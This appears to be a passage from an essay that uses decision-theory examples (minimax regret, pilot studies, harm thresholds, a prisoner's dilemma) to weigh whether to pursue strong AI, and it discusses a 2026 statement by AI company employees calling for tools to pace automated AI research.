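This is probably the best argument from uncertainty to optimism, and many people seem to mean something like it when they say we might as well try. But the result comes from the large prize, not the uncertainty. If p could only be between 0.1 and 0.25, the largest regrets would be 10 for trying and 5 for not trying, and the council should stay out. Decision theory also gives no reason to prefer minimax regret to maximin, as Dominitz and Manski emphasize, so a cautious council isn't irrational.

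The council may have better options than trying or not trying. Suppose a pilot study costing 2 would show whether the project can work, and the council would pay the remaining 20 only if it can. The average gain is then 80p − 2, which is 6 at the bottom of the range and 46 at the top. The pilot is better than either alternative for every p in the range. Real pilots are less informative, but the same reasoning explains why an agnostic can reasonably fund a good deal of research that she doesn't expect to succeed.

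Now suppose that success also does harm worth 90, perhaps to people outside the project. Success is then worth only 10, less than the project costs. Trying loses 19 on average if p is 0.1 and 14 if p is 0.6, so the council should not try, whichever method it uses. Under minimax regret, the council should not try if the harm exceeds about 43. If the harm exceeds about 67, trying is worse than not trying for every p in the range.

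### Expecting strong machines without wanting them soon

Whether to welcome strong machines therefore depends heavily on how much harm they would cause, which is a separate question from whether they will succeed. If the harm in the example were 120, success would be worse than failure, so the more confident someone was that the machines would succeed, the more reason they would have not to try.

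Many people who build AI have begun to think along these lines. In July 2026, employees of the leading companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development deliberately. More than 1,300 people had signed by the time Fist and Khan wrote *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*.

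Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist, said when he signed that the companies were very close to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. He was very optimistic about AI's abilities, and he also said it would bring unprecedented risks.

The signers wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown, although the headline of Gold (2026), *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, suggests that they did. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the signers, went further in September. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that he called on companies to slow their rollout of increasingly powerful tools.

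Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which a company could, without hypocrisy, build something quickly while asking for ways to slow it down. Suppose two companies each get 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, but if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer an agreement to slow down. We therefore can't infer from a company's speed that its staff welcome it.

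Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, point out that the signers' case rests on three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be very risky, and that building the option to slow down is a good way to deal with the risk. An agnostic may doubt the first claim and still support some preparation. If preparation would prevent a loss 50 times its cost if the danger is real, it is worthwhile whenever the danger is more than 2 percent likely. Fist and Khan recommend "low-regret" policies of this sort, which would do little damage if the risks prove overblown.

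The downsides of developing tools to pace automated research might not be that small. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that some signers had doubts. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.
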